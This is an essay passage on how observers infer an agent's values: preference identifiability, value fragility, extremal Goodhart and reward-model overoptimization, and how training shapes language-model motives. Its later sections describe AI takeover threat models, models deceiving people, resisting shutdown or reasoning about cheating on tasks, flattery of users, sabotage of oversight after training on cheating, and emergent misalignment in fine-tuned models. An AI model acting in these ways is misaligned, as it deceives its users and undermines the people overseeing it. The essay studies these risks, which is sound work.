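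The fourth step is a conjecture, as Armstrong and Mindermann say, but they have some evidence for it. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation would have to separate the bias in each person's bid from their liking for chocolate. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, so a sensible explanation of someone's behaviour contains information about the person explaining it. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked about the Allais paradox, a well-known puzzle about gambles, participants disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing arguments.

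The conjecture is less convincing for simpler agents. The shortest description of how a chess program plays is probably something like its own code, which searches for moves that lead to a win. The sensible explanation would then be about as short as any other, so simplicity would no longer count against it. But simplicity would not count much against the reversed explanation either, in which the program wants to lose and always picks the worst move for that purpose. Even the few extra characters for the minus signs may not favour the sensible explanation, because engineers often write programs that minimise a penalty instead of maximising a reward. In a language built around penalties, the sensible explanation might be the one that needs the minus signs.

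Armstrong and Mindermann considered other ways of measuring simplicity. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not help. Requiring a simple reward function does not help either, because the simplest one belongs to an agent that wants nothing. Requiring a simple planner fails because always choosing the action with the highest reward and always choosing the one with the lowest are both very simple rules. A rule that the planner and the reward function must be about equally complicated would exclude all three degenerate explanations, but one could get around it by using one of them for half of the agent's situations and another for the rest. One could also invent a programming language that expresses the sensible explanation in a single character, but only if one already knew that explanation.

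### What the result leaves out

A creature that always acts against its own desires may not make sense. On Lewis's account, a desire is partly defined by the good reasons it gives its owner for acting as they do. If the creature has never avoided the blue door, it is hard to see what its hatred of the door consists in. A creature that wants nothing is easier to make sense of, and that may well be true of one this simple. But if an agent is something whose behaviour we can usefully explain by its goals, such a creature is not an agent. These points rule out two of the degenerate explanations by definition, leaving the one on which every agent rationally wants exactly what it does. That explanation satisfies the Rationalization Principle perfectly, but implies that the smoker has no wish to quit and that a gambler who always loses enjoys losing. To avoid it, we need charity or some other assumption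 about what agents are likely to want.

Another objection is that we usually know more about an agent than its behaviour. If we know that a creature evolved, for instance, we might infer that it wants food, since animals that did not would have starved. But natural selection acts on what animals do, so a creature that wanted to starve and always failed would leave just as many descendants as one that wanted to eat and succeeded. We feel sure that evolved creatures want to eat because we have already decided what some of them want, starting with ourselves. We also cannot infer an animal's goals directly from what evolution favours, since many people use contraception even though evolution favours reproduction.

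Internal structure looks more promising, and Armstrong and Mindermann give an example of how it could help. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. Bob is playing as if he had that pair, and Alice calls his bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to lose because she is attracted to Bob and hopes to flatter him. In that case, she calls because his confidence has convinced her that he has the better hand. The two possible reward functions are exact opposites, but they produce the same action.

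If we could read the procedure in Alice's head, we might be able to tell. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%. The other estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is below 50%. This works only if we know that the quantity being compared with 50% is her estimated chance of winning. Somebody may have labelled it in a computer program, perhaps accurately, but brains and neural networks have no such labels.

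Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need "normative assumptions" about which preferences are plausible and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They compare this to David Hume's claim that one cannot derive what ought to be from what is. Examples in Gorman and Armstrong's *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) include the assumptions that a person who is red in the face and shouting insults at you is probably angry, that this is not a good thing, and that moral values matter more than tastes. People rarely state such assumptions because nearly everyone shares them, which would explain why we often agree about what other people want. Gorman and Armstrong think a complete list would be far too complicated to write by hand.

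Their paper also shows what can go wrong without such assumptions. In a simulation, a recommendation system picks one of 1,000 videos each day, aiming to get a user to watch it to the end. Users are more likely to finish videos that suit their preferences, but also videos that exploit their weaknesses, for example with cliffhangers. A system with complete information about its users got them to finish about 77% of its videos, and left them worse off than if they had done something else. A system that always picked the video that best suited the user's preferences got users to finish only about 46%, but left them better off. These figures depend on numbers that Gorman and Armstrong chose, but a real company could easily make the same mistake of treating whatever people watch as what they value.

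### Recovering human preferences

Researchers have made some progress in inferring what people want, given suitable assumptions. Evans and colleagues built two human weaknesses, false beliefs and temptation, into their model. They represent temptation by dividing the value of anything d days away by 1 + d. Under this rule, $100 today beats $110 tomorrow, because 110 divided by 2 is 55. But $110 in 31 days beats $100 in 30 days, by about 3.4 to 3.2. When the thirtieth day arrives, the person changes their mind and takes the $100.

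Evans and colleagues then considered people walking to lunch on a simple map. Alice sets off towards a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. Beth takes a longer route to the café that avoids the shop. A model that allows only for random error explains both choices poorly, because an identical doughnut shop was closer to Alice's starting point and Beth had a shorter route to the café. A model that includes temptation can explain Alice as preferring the café but not foreseeing her own weakness, and Beth as foreseeing hers. In another case, a person chose doughnuts twice and the café once. The model with temptation still gave a 59% probability that this person preferred the café, whereas a model without it gave a higher probability to a preference for doughnuts.

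To test these conclusions, Evans and colleagues showed people the same maps. The 120 participants gave the highest ratings to explanations in which the walker gave in to temptation or avoided it. Of 50 participants asked about the person who mostly chose doughnuts, 54% inferred a preference for the café. With a margin of error of 7 points, that result is hard to distinguish from an even split. More importantly, agreement with human judges shows only that the model makes the same inferences as people. The walkers were fictional, so nobody could check either set of inferences against real preferences. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard than human judgment as a priority.

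Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, present a model of how people learn one another's motives. It allows for random error but not for particular biases. One player chooses between two ways of giving points to both players, and an observer tries to work out how much the chooser cares about each player's points. A simplified case shows how the inference works. Suppose the chooser is equally likely to be one of four types:

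- generous, valuing both players' points equally
- selfish, caring only about their own points
- competitive, wanting more points for themselves and fewer for the other player
- masochistic, wanting to lose points and not caring about the other player

The chooser gives up 2 points, and the other player gains 4. Under the random-error formula above with α = 1, a generous or masochistic player would make this choice 88% of the time, a selfish one 12% of the time and a competitive one almost never. The observer should now assign a probability of about 47% to the chooser being generous and the same to the chooser being masochistic. Next, the chooser picks an option that gives them 2 more points and the other player 4 more. A masochist would rarely do that, so the probability that the chooser is generous rises to about 81%.

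A fifth type could be a player who wants both players to lose points but always favours the wrong option for that goal, exactly as strongly as a generous player favours the right option for its own. This player makes every choice with the same probability as a generous one, so no sequence of choices can change the odds between them. The observer can dismiss the fifth type only by giving it a very low probability at the start.

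Stanley and colleagues ran 945 simulated pairs of players for 24 rounds each. By the end, the observers' estimates of the choosers' altruism had a correlation of 0.89 with the true values, though it was lower when the choosers were more erratic. When 83 people watched four computer-controlled players, the model also matched their predictions better than any of over 15,000 models that sorted players into a few fixed types. In a further experiment, 73 students played one another. The fitted model suggests that most of them cared somewhat about a stranger's points, but about nine times as much about their own. These last figures may be right, but nobody knows the students' true preferences, so estimates can be checked only for the simulated and computer-controlled players.

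One of the four computer-controlled players was masochistic, and under the model its choices indicate a preference for losing points. Someone watching a person play that way might wonder whether the player had misread the instructions. The model excludes this explanation because it assumes that players choose what they like more often than what they don't.

The choice of assumptions can even determine whether unlimited data would be enough to identify preferences. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, studied programs that learn from people's comparisons of short clips of behaviour. In one example, a car is speeding towards a brick wall but has not yet hit it, while another car escapes a crash with only a scrape. People who judge each clip by the rewards within it should prefer the first, since nothing bad has happened so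 far, while people who judge by the quality of the driving decisions should prefer the second, as most people probably would. Knox and colleagues proved that if people judge by the quality of decisions, enough comparisons will identify a reward function that leads to the right behaviour, but if they judge by the rewards in the clip, there are cases in which no number of comparisons is enough. The decision-quality model also predicted real people's comparisons better, but the proof applies only to people who judge in the way it assumes.

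### Do these assumptions apply to non-humans?

We can reasonably guess that Alice gave in to temptation because most of us have walked into a doughnut shop against our better judgment. Suppose astronomers found that a civilization had half built enormous structures around more than a dozen stars and abandoned each one. Its members might keep losing interest, or lack the resources to finish. They might care more about building than about the result, or need only half a structure. Human judges would probably agree on the explanation that sounded most like a human failing, but their agreement would be weak evidence about the builders.

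With AI systems, the usual difficulty is telling inability from unwillingness. A system that fails to find a flaw in a piece of software may be unable to find it, or may have a reason to leave it there. These are different combinations of planner and reward function, but they produce the same failure. Tasks that are easy for a person can be hard for a machine, so asking whether the task was easy, as people often do, doesn't settle the question. For example, language models that wrote competent essays have miscounted the letters in a word.

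Some assumptions do not depend on human psychology. Agents that pursue goals should generally do better, by their own standards, when a problem is easier or when they know more. Suppose we put windows in the two doors so the creature can see that the seeds are behind the red one. If it now picks red, it probably wanted seeds all along. A creature that hated seeds and planned perversely would also pick red, but then extra information would have made it worse at getting what it wanted, which the assumption makes unlikely. The choice would also fit a creature that likes blue doors without windows and red doors with seeds behind them, so we also have to assume that its tastes are not so contrived.

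These assumptions are weaker than charity, because they require the agent to be somewhat competent but not to resemble us. An observer could use them with an octopus or an alien as well as with an AI system, and choice experiments on language models rely on similar ones. But the observer must be able to change the agent's situation, which astronomers can't do for a distant civilization. The assumptions also work best with an agent that ignores the observer. If the creature understood why somebody had put in the windows, it might choose a door to influence the observer's conclusions.

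## Why values that agree in ordinary cases can diverge in extreme ones

An observer could work out exactly what an agent prefers in every situation it has faced and still be wrong about what it would do with much more power. Suppose, for example, that there are x units of one good and y units of another. Agent A values the square root of x × y, so it needs some of both goods, while agent B values only x.

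So far, x and y have always risen and fallen together. If one option offers 4 units of each good and another offers 9, A and B both value the options at 4 and 9. They agree on every choice, and nobody could tell them apart without seeing a choice where more x meant less y.

Then B gets 100 units to divide between the goods as it likes. It chooses x = 100 and y = 0, which A values at 0, compared with 50 for an even split. This is an example of extremal Goodhart. B's approval was a perfect proxy for A's while the goods came together, but not once B could separate them. Most of A's loss comes from the last ten units, since A would still have valued x = 90 and y = 10 at 30.

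Now suppose B wants 20 units of x and doesn't care what happens after that. B puts 20 units into x and leaves the other 80 to A, who adds 30 to x and puts 50 into y. Both agents get everything they want, even though B doesn't care about y. This works because the x that B wants also counts for A. If B had to use up its 20 units, A would have only 80 to divide and would end up with 40 of each.

### The fragility of value

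In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky (2009) makes the best-known claim that real values behave like A's. He argues that a future which doesn't inherit human values in detail will contain "almost nothing of worth". Each of his examples removes one thing. A mind with every human value except the dislike of repetition might replay one excellent experience forever. A mind that valued the feeling of discovery or friendship, but not real discoveries or friends, might settle for the feelings. A third might make real discoveries with nobody conscious to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky says he doesn't quite know whether this is possible.

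In these examples value works like a product, where one factor of zero makes the total zero. Yudkowsky claims only that some losses would have this effect. He also expects the objection that any intelligent mind would get bored. He replies that most minds that maximise something would look for better options only while the search was worthwhile, and would then repeat the best one they had found. He says he would be happy with a galactic civilization whose pleasures he could not understand. But the wish for a varied and surprising universe is a human value, so he doesn't expect agents without it to produce one.

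Scott Alexander (2018) points out in *The tails coming apart as metaphor for life* that the person with the strongest arms usually has a strong grip, but rarely the strongest. Which countries rank as happiest also depends on the measure. Surveys that ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10 put Scandinavian countries first, while surveys that ask how much positive emotion people feel put Latin American countries first. Two people could learn the word "happy" from easy cases, such as a rich man with a loving family and a prisoner in constant pain, and not notice that they meant different things by it until they compared Finland with Costa Rica.

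Alexander thinks utilitarians, religious believers and people who live by strict rules mostly agree about theft and charity because they all fitted their moral systems to the same everyday cases. Given the power to rearrange the universe, a utilitarian might fill it with drugged rats and a believer with people singing hymns. He notes that this divergence is worse than the one in the strength example. If arm strength and grip strength have a correlation of 0.9, someone four standard deviations above average in one will on average be 3.6 above average in the other, but the utilitarian's ideal universe might horrify the believer. Little is lost if the correlation holds at the extremes, so the strong claim about fragility requires the correlation to break down there.

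Alexander finds the same conflict in himself, because his intuitions follow several moral systems at once and give no clear answer when those systems disagree. If this is common, there may be no fact about what some agents would want in extreme cases, no matter how well we knew them.

### Other people as extreme optimisers

Carlsmith's essay *An even deeper atheism* gives a general version of the argument. The values of two agents, A and B, may be correlated across the options an agent can reach today. A very powerful agent searches a far larger space, where the correlation may disappear. If it does, A can't infer how good an outcome is for A from the fact that it is the best possible for B. A should expect it to be worth about as much as a random arrangement of matter, which is close to nothing by most human values. Carlsmith doesn't consider the argument airtight, because it still needs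 an explanation of when and why the correlation breaks down.

Nothing in the argument is specific to machines or aliens, so it also applies to other people. Carlsmith has friends who would accept repeating the best experience forever, or living in a machine that supplied perfect illusions. By Yudkowsky's standard, these friends would destroy nearly all value if they ran the universe. Utilitarians who want as much happiness as possible may agree about almost everything today with those who want only to prevent suffering, but the first group's ideal future is full of bliss and the second group's could be empty. Two egoists want different things from the start. Taken far enough, the argument implies that each of us should distrust everyone else, and even our own future selves after we read a moving book.

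Carlsmith says nobody has defended the convenient hypothesis that humans, who share genes, bodies and much of their culture, would agree if they thought for long enough. He also asks how much similarity agreement would require. He still doesn't accept the bleak conclusion. He expects that many humans would produce a far better future than a random one, and thinks much of the danger comes from assuming that someone has unlimited power. People with different values live together now partly because laws and rivals keep any of them from gaining that much power.

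A reader of the essay objected that, by this reasoning, population growth should be bad for us because it adds people whose values differ from ours. The objection works against a general fear of agents with different values, but not against the narrower argument about agents that nobody can restrain.

### Three claims that come apart

In a later essay, Carlsmith (2024), in *Value fragility and AI takeover*, separates claims that people often run together.

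| Claim | Carlsmith's verdict |
|---|---|
| Value fragility: if two agents' values on reflection differ slightly, a future optimised very hard for one will be worth little to the other | False for some pairs of values, unsettled in general |
| Extremely non-convergent reflection: agents who start out slightly different will end up with at least somewhat different values on reflection | Probably false, since small variations on one person would often converge |
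| Extreme optimisation: sophisticated agents with mature technology will in fact optimise that hard | Open |

The claim that people's values would differ on reflection is independent of the claim that values different from yours would lead somewhere terrible if pursued hard enough. The second could be true even if many different people converged on one set of values. If both are true, you would dislike almost anyone else's ideal future. When Carlsmith tries to imagine the futures that various humans would choose on reflection, he would not be surprised to find them pretty great. That is one person's intuition about his own species, and it offers no reassurance about aliens, whose values may start out far from ours.

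His doubts about the third claim apply more widely. An agent might care about how it acts as well as about results, or care only about the next few years, and it might not maximise anything. How much optimisation it takes before a difference in values matters also depends on how large the difference is. An agent that wants only paperclips would produce results we dislike even with weak optimisation. A system that tried to be helpful and honest, but had slightly odd ideas of both, might behave well across a much wider range of situations.

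Carlsmith has not found a strong argument that dividing power among many agents makes the problem less serious when none of them shares one's own values, though many people feel that it does. A universe shared between makers of staples and makers of thumbtacks may be no better than one full of paperclips. The simple example of A and B suggests that division protects A if each thing A needs is valued by at least one agent. If B controls half of the 100 units and an agent that values only y controls the other half, they will choose x = 50 and y = 50, which is the best possible result for A, although neither has A's values. If the second agent wants some third good instead, A gets nothing.

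### Which small differences matter

Carlsmith reports Katja Grace's objection that Yudkowsky's examples are rather specific kinds of slight difference. Each removes an entire component of human value, while a mistake in learning someone's values might only get the balance a little wrong. Her objection holds in the simple case. Suppose A gives the goods equal weight, while B values x^0.6 × y^0.4. With 100 units, B chooses x = 60 and y = 40, and A gets 49 out of a possible 50. Even with exponents of 0.9 and 0.1, A gets 30, and A's value falls to zero only if B ignores y completely.

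Some differences in values that look tiny in ordinary conditions become disastrous in extreme ones. Two civilizations might value art equally, while the second also values gold a thousandth as much per unit. As long as a unit of resources makes one unit of either, both civilizations put everything into art. If a new technology makes 10,000 units of gold from each unit of resources, the second civilization gets ten times as much value from making gold as from making art, so it stops making art altogether.

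The pleasure in gold does so much harm because nothing limits it. *On the fragility of values* considers an agent that maximises W + U, where U stands for our values and W for something else. If W can only vary between 0 and 1, the agent would never give up more than one unit of U, because W can rise by at most 1. As long as losing one unit of U matters little, the result is a good world. The essay concludes that values are reasonably robust once fully specified, but fragile while they are being defined. Leaving out y is a failure of definition, and a large one, because B values the outcome x = 100 and y = 0 at 100, while A values it at 0.

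### Satiable values, harm avoidance and mutual concern

An agent whose values are easy to satisfy has less reason to fight for control. Suppose an AI system could get 99% of everything it wants in a world that humans run, but would need the rest of the galaxy to get the last 1%. If a failed takeover would leave it with nothing, it should try only if its chance of success is above 99%. If a human future is worthless to it, any chance of success is better than none. Carlsmith draws attention to this second case, in which value fragility also applies in reverse, so that our success looks like a catastrophe to the other agent. Two civilizations meeting in space could regard each other this way. But values that are easy to satisfy offer little protection against an agent that could take over easily and safely, because even a 1% gain would then be worth taking.

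Values focused on avoiding harm are a different kind of exception. Someone who cares only about preventing suffering has little to fear from a universe of paperclips or bare rock, because neither contains suffering. That person would consider a random arrangement of matter good, so the argument from extremal Goodhart no longer shows that the outcome would be bad. The exception fails if the other agent produces suffering as a by-product. A reader of *On the fragility of values* pointed out that the modern world produces a lot of carbon dioxide without anybody trying to maximise it.

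Mutual concern can also prevent the worst outcomes, sometimes with very little sacrifice. If B values x plus one tenth of whatever A gets, it chooses x = 99.75 and y = 0.25. B gives up 0.25% of its x, and A gets 5, a tenth of its best possible result. If B's concern rises to one half, A gets 22. A little concern helps A this much because A badly needs its first few units of y.

Limited concern for another agent achieves nothing for that agent if its values are harder to satisfy. If A wanted only y and valued every unit equally, and B valued each unit of y at half a unit of x, B would still put everything into x. Carlsmith gives a more everyday example, in which he would like to be nice to every ant but has too many other priorities for this to affect what he does. He also thinks credible promises to share power could partly substitute for concern, since they would make the other agent less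 afraid of losing control.

### How errors behave at the extremes

When and why the correlation breaks down is partly a mathematical question. El-Mhamdi and Hoang write the measure M as the goal G plus an error ξ, and ask what happens to G among the candidates with the highest M:

M = G + ξ

As in the earlier example of noise, G could be an agent's agreement with our values and M its test score. If G and the error ξ are independent, the answer depends on how quickly very large errors become rare.

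Suppose G is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, with an average of 0.5, and the errors follow an exponential distribution with an average of 0.1. Among the top 10% of candidates by score, the average of G is 0.90. It is still 0.90 among the top 1% and the top one in a million, so selecting more strictly neither raises nor lowers the average.

If the errors still average 0.1 but follow a power law, huge errors are rare but much less so. With a density proportional to ξ^−3.5, the same calculation gives:

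| Candidates kept | Average of G |
|---|---|
| All | 0.50 |
| Top 4% | 0.92 |
| Top 1 in 2,600 | 0.64 |
| Top 1 in 400,000 | 0.52 |

When selection is extreme, almost every candidate that qualifies does so because of an enormous error in its score, and its real merit hardly matters. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that in this case the score and the goal become negatively correlated among the top candidates. Selecting harder loses the gains from moderate selection, but it doesn't push average merit below its starting level.

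If the goal also follows a power law, the result depends on whether the goal or the score's error has the heavier tail. When extremely good candidates are more common than extremely misleading scores, the score becomes an excellent guide at the top, and when they are less common, it eventually misleads. It may start to mislead only under very strong selection. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, this happens only when someone selects about the top one in 4 million, so an observer who had tested a few thousand agents would have seen nothing wrong.

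The result can be much worse if the error depends on the goal, G. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which errors have the same average and variance for every candidate, but the errors for worse candidates have heavier tails. As selection gets stronger, the average G of the selected candidates falls without limit.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommendation program whose designers underestimated how hooked users would get on what they had already seen. Across 100,000 versions of the program, the designers' measure had a correlation of 0.8 with users' real satisfaction. The version that scored highest on that measure had a real satisfaction score of 986, while the best available version scored 56,539. They don't offer this as strong evidence about real systems, but it shows that a measure can have a correlation of 0.8 with satisfaction overall and still select a version far worse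 than the best.

Majka and El-Mhamdi dropped the assumption of independence in 2025. For normal distributions, they found that the benign case, in which the goal keeps rising with the score, survives as long as the goal varies more than the error. If a and b are the variances of the goal and the error, c is their covariance, and m is a high threshold for the score, then the average goal above the threshold is roughly:

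m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

Without the condition on the variances, a higher score can mean a worse agent. For example, with a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the formula gives −m/4. This could happen if the agents with the worst values tried hardest to look good, even without heavy tails.

In the second case, errors follow a power law and large errors go with poor candidates. As the threshold rises, the average value of the goal falls to its minimum. Surprisingly, it falls faster when the tail is lighter. Doubling the threshold cuts the average to a quarter for one tail and to a sixteenth for a lighter one. An observer therefore needs to know both how heavy the tail of the error is and whether the most misleading agents tend to be the worst ones. Ordinary tests provide little evidence about either, because they contain so few extreme cases.

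### The curves for reward models

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this kind of failure in language models from the GPT-3 series. They needed far more human judgements than they could afford, so they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate its judgements. Then they optimised a language model against the smaller models and recorded how the large "gold" model scored the answers.

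They used two methods. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the small reward model picks its favourite. Reinforcement learning instead changes the language model itself. The gold score R rose at first and then fell, along a different curve for each method:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new distribution of answers has moved from the original one. The constant α describes the early gains and β how quickly they shrink, and both can differ between the two methods. On the first curve, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. On the second, it returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times the peak distance. For example, if α were 1 and β were 0.25, picking the best of about 150 answers would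 give the highest gold score, and picking the best of 24 million would be no better than taking the first answer.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, then found that it held up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β. More data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimization but went wrong at about the same distance, though the researchers tested only two sizes.

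Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the extremal mechanism, because independent, normally distributed noise could shrink the gains but not reverse them. The small reward models agreed with the large one about ordinary answers, but optimisation produced answers unlike any the small models had learned from. This is the clearest measured example of two similar sets of preferences diverging under optimisation, but both sets belonged to reward models. The experiment leaves out any gap between the judgements people give and what they want, and related reward models may share mistakes that people would not make.

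One precaution is to penalise a system for moving too far from its original behaviour. In these experiments the penalty improved the gold score no more than stopping early would have, though the result may depend on the training settings. Majka and El-Mhamdi describe a 2024 proof that, when rewards are heavy-tailed, there is always some system with an arbitrarily high measured reward but a low penalty and a low true reward. For example, if one answer in a million earned a measured reward of a billion, the average would rise by 1,000, while nearly every answer an observer might sample stayed the same. The proof does not show that training would find such a system.

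## What an AI's training tells us about its values

We know far more about an AI system's origin than we could about an alien's. Its developers chose the training data, recorded the process and can run it again with one thing changed, whereas evolution on any given planet happens only once. Knowing this history may help us narrow the range of values the system could have.

A large language model begins as a neural network with random parameters. During pretraining, it predicts the next word in a huge collection of text, most of it by human authors. After each batch of predictions, a procedure called gradient descent adjusts the parameters so that the right words would have been slightly more likely. Developers then fine-tune the network by training it further on a smaller set of examples, and use reinforcement learning to strengthen whatever produces highly rated answers. Nobody writes values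 into the network at any stage, so although the developers know what they rewarded, they have to infer what the system came to care about, if it cares about anything.

### Squirrels and ice cream

Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Nate Soares expect such inferences to fail. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that training will give a powerful AI a messy set of strange drives that happened to earn high scores. In Joe Carlsmith's account of their argument, this leads to disaster because the world that best satisfied those drives would be worthless to humans, and a superintelligent AI would be able to bring it about.

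*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to the book, explains the first claim with squirrels. Hiding nuts as part of a plan to survive the winter and have young would take a brain that understood winter, and the ancestors of squirrels had to survive many winters without such a brain. Those with an urge to hide nuts survived more often, so squirrels today hide nuts because they want to. Yudkowsky and Soares think gradient descent works similarly, by strengthening whatever improves behaviour most easily, whether or not the developers intended it.

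Human tastes have a similar history. Sweet foods used to be nutritious, so liking sweetness helped our ancestors reproduce, but now the foods that taste best are often bad for us. On the Clearer Thinking podcast, Soares said that better technology had turned a small difference between what people pursued and what was good for them into a big one. He expects the helpfulness of today's AI systems to break down in the same way. This is extremal Goodhart again, except that here the agent itself wants the proxy.

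The book also imagines aliens who know how human taste evolved and try to predict our favourite food. They might guess bear fat with honey and salt. They would be right that we like fat, sugar and salt, but they would not have thought of ice cream. In this example, knowing an agent's training narrows the possibilities a good deal but does not identify what the agent will choose once it can make almost anything.

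Yudkowsky and Soares add that training data can be ambiguous. A system can earn the same reward by being helpful or by getting people to say it is helpful, and they think chatbots' habit of flattering users shows that training produces the second behavior. But they also point out that developers often rewarded flattery. In those cases the data was not ambiguous, and the system learned to flatter because it was rewarded for doing so.

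### Is training like natural selection?

Quintin Pope's *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* argued before the book came out that the analogy compares the wrong things. Natural selection acts on genes, which set up a brain's learning process and determine what it finds rewarding. People's values form later, through experience. Gradient descent acts directly on the parameters, where a system stores what it has learned. Our ancestors also had no concept of genetic fitness, so natural selection could not have attached a reward to it. But a language model learns what "honest" means during pretraining, before anybody tries to make it honest.

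Pope also denies that the move from the savanna to the modern city resembles an AI system's move from training to use. A child who grows up near an ice-cream shop is a new learner with the same reward circuits as its ancestors. The child tries ice cream, finds it rewarding and comes back for more. A closer comparison would be an adult hunter-gatherer brought to the shop and asked to choose before tasting anything. Pope concludes only that developers should not reward an AI for bad actions. He admits this is hard, because developers often use learned reward functions and don't know exactly what those functions reward.

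This is a good objection to using human history as a record of how one trained mind behaves in new surroundings. The analogy holds better for a system that keeps learning after its developers stop checking what earns it reward, because such a system is more like the child. Even if the analogy fails, that does not show that training works well.

*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent*, another reply to the book, suggests that training a model for a particular task is more like breeding animals than like natural selection. Unlike natural selection, a dog breeder has a purpose and can deliberately stop breeding from dogs that bite. But a breeder can only select for behavior they can observe, and may get a dog that avoids biting only while the breeder is watching. Human evolution also provides examples for both sides, because natural selection has had successes as well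 as failures. It made people care about their brothers and sisters, and most still do, even in cities their ancestors could not have imagined.

Pope and Yudkowsky agree that a system need not end up wanting whatever its training procedure measures. Pope says systems almost never do. A language model is trained to predict text, but if you tell it that it can influence its future training data, it does not simply choose the text that would be easiest to predict. The two disagree about what values form instead. Pope thinks that developers can produce only a small range of minds in the near future, partly because they nearly all train on human text. Even if he is right, all the minds in that range could still differ from ours.

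Carlsmith is more cautious. He thinks concepts such as honesty and harm are more likely to shape a model's motives because the model acquires them early, although it could understand them perfectly without caring about them. He also thinks pessimists count the evidence unevenly. Many people took the disturbing behaviour of Sydney, Microsoft's 2023 Bing chatbot, as evidence that AI is hard to align, so they should count the lack of more such incidents as evidence against that view. He notes that when AI systems have deceived people or resisted shutdown, they have mostly done so for reasons people can recognise, such as finishing a task.

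Carlsmith still thinks it plausible that AIs' motives are quite alien. In a December 2025 talk, he read out a model's reasoning about whether to cheat on a task. The model kept repeating phrases such as "they parted illusions". He found this creepy but was unsure what to make of it. Strange language is weak evidence of strange values, because a system could use an odd private shorthand while pursuing an ordinary goal.

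### Do safe motives have to be humanlike?

Carlsmith, who wrote his essay shortly before joining the AI company Anthropic, then asks what would follow if AI motives were alien. He accepts value fragility for long-term goals for the sake of argument, but value fragility matters mainly for an AI that runs the universe. He thinks developers should instead build systems that follow instructions without "going rogue", for example by seizing power or resisting shutdown.

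Such a system needs a reliable aversion to certain actions more than it needs the right picture of an ideal future. Someone with a strict rule against lying would refuse to tell one lie now even if refusing led them to tell five later. An AI could have a similar rule against seizing power without sharing our ideas about art or friendship. Carlsmith thinks the book shows at most that some of an AI's many drives would make power attractive. The AI might still refuse to take it because it disliked the means, feared failure or was satisfied with what it had.

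Carlsmith compares this to image recognition. People can alter a picture of a gorilla so that a program labels it a school bus, which no human would do, yet such programs are reliable enough for many uses. A system that behaves in alien ways on some inputs won't necessarily fail on the inputs that matter, or fail catastrophically. The comparison is less reassuring for a capable agent, however. People usually find the pictures that fool these programs by searching for mistakes, and an agent that badly wants a result may search its own rules for loopholes. Carlsmith takes this problem seriously. An AI that will not lie, for example, might find a way to take over without saying anything false. He also thinks alien motives would make it harder to predict how a rule will apply in a new case.

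If Carlsmith is right, we can ask whether an AI would refuse a particular class of actions, rather than what it values overall. This narrower question is easier to test, although nobody can safely stage the most dangerous situations in which the AI might need to refuse.

### The coin at the end of the level

Controlled experiments can test some of these claims on a small scale. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding obstacles. It had kept its skills but was not using them to get the coin. The researchers called this goal misgeneralisation.

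The experiment is evidence about the agent's goal as well as its behaviour, because an agent that jumps over everything in its way seems to be heading for something. But we can't tell from it whether the agent wanted to reach the end wall or just had a habit of going right. Someone who studied only the training levels could have seen that "get the coin" and "go to the end" would earn the same reward, but not which of the two the agent would learn.

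### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported fine-tuning GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on 6,000 examples of computer code with security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to some questions unrelated to code, for instance by praising dictators or recommending crimes. They called this emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) recounts that 20% of the model's answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, but only 6% of its answers to a set of 48 questions chosen in advance. The broader effect largely disappeared when the researchers presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, so the code alone was not enough to cause it.

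OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) found the same effect after training models on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Training on good advice did not have this effect. Subtly wrong advice led to slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

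Broad misalignment also appeared when Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model, o3-mini, for wrong answers. Each reward was a single number, which carries very little information about what character the model should have, so they suspect that training strengthened something already in the model. By contrast, rewarding models for cheating on real coding tasks made them more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly malicious. Data written by humans caused broad misalignment only when the model became slightly incoherent or was already slightly misaligned. Most of the dramatic results come from artificial data, so they may overstate the risk from ordinary training.

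### Explanations of the effect

The leading explanation is that the model learns what kind of character is speaking. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. Identifying the speaker helps a model predict the next word, so pretraining may teach it to imitate many personas. Later training may then build an assistant from them. If this is right, the assistant's values come from parts of human authors' personas, including some that nobody meant to include. A model trained to give bad advice without comment might learn to play a malicious character.

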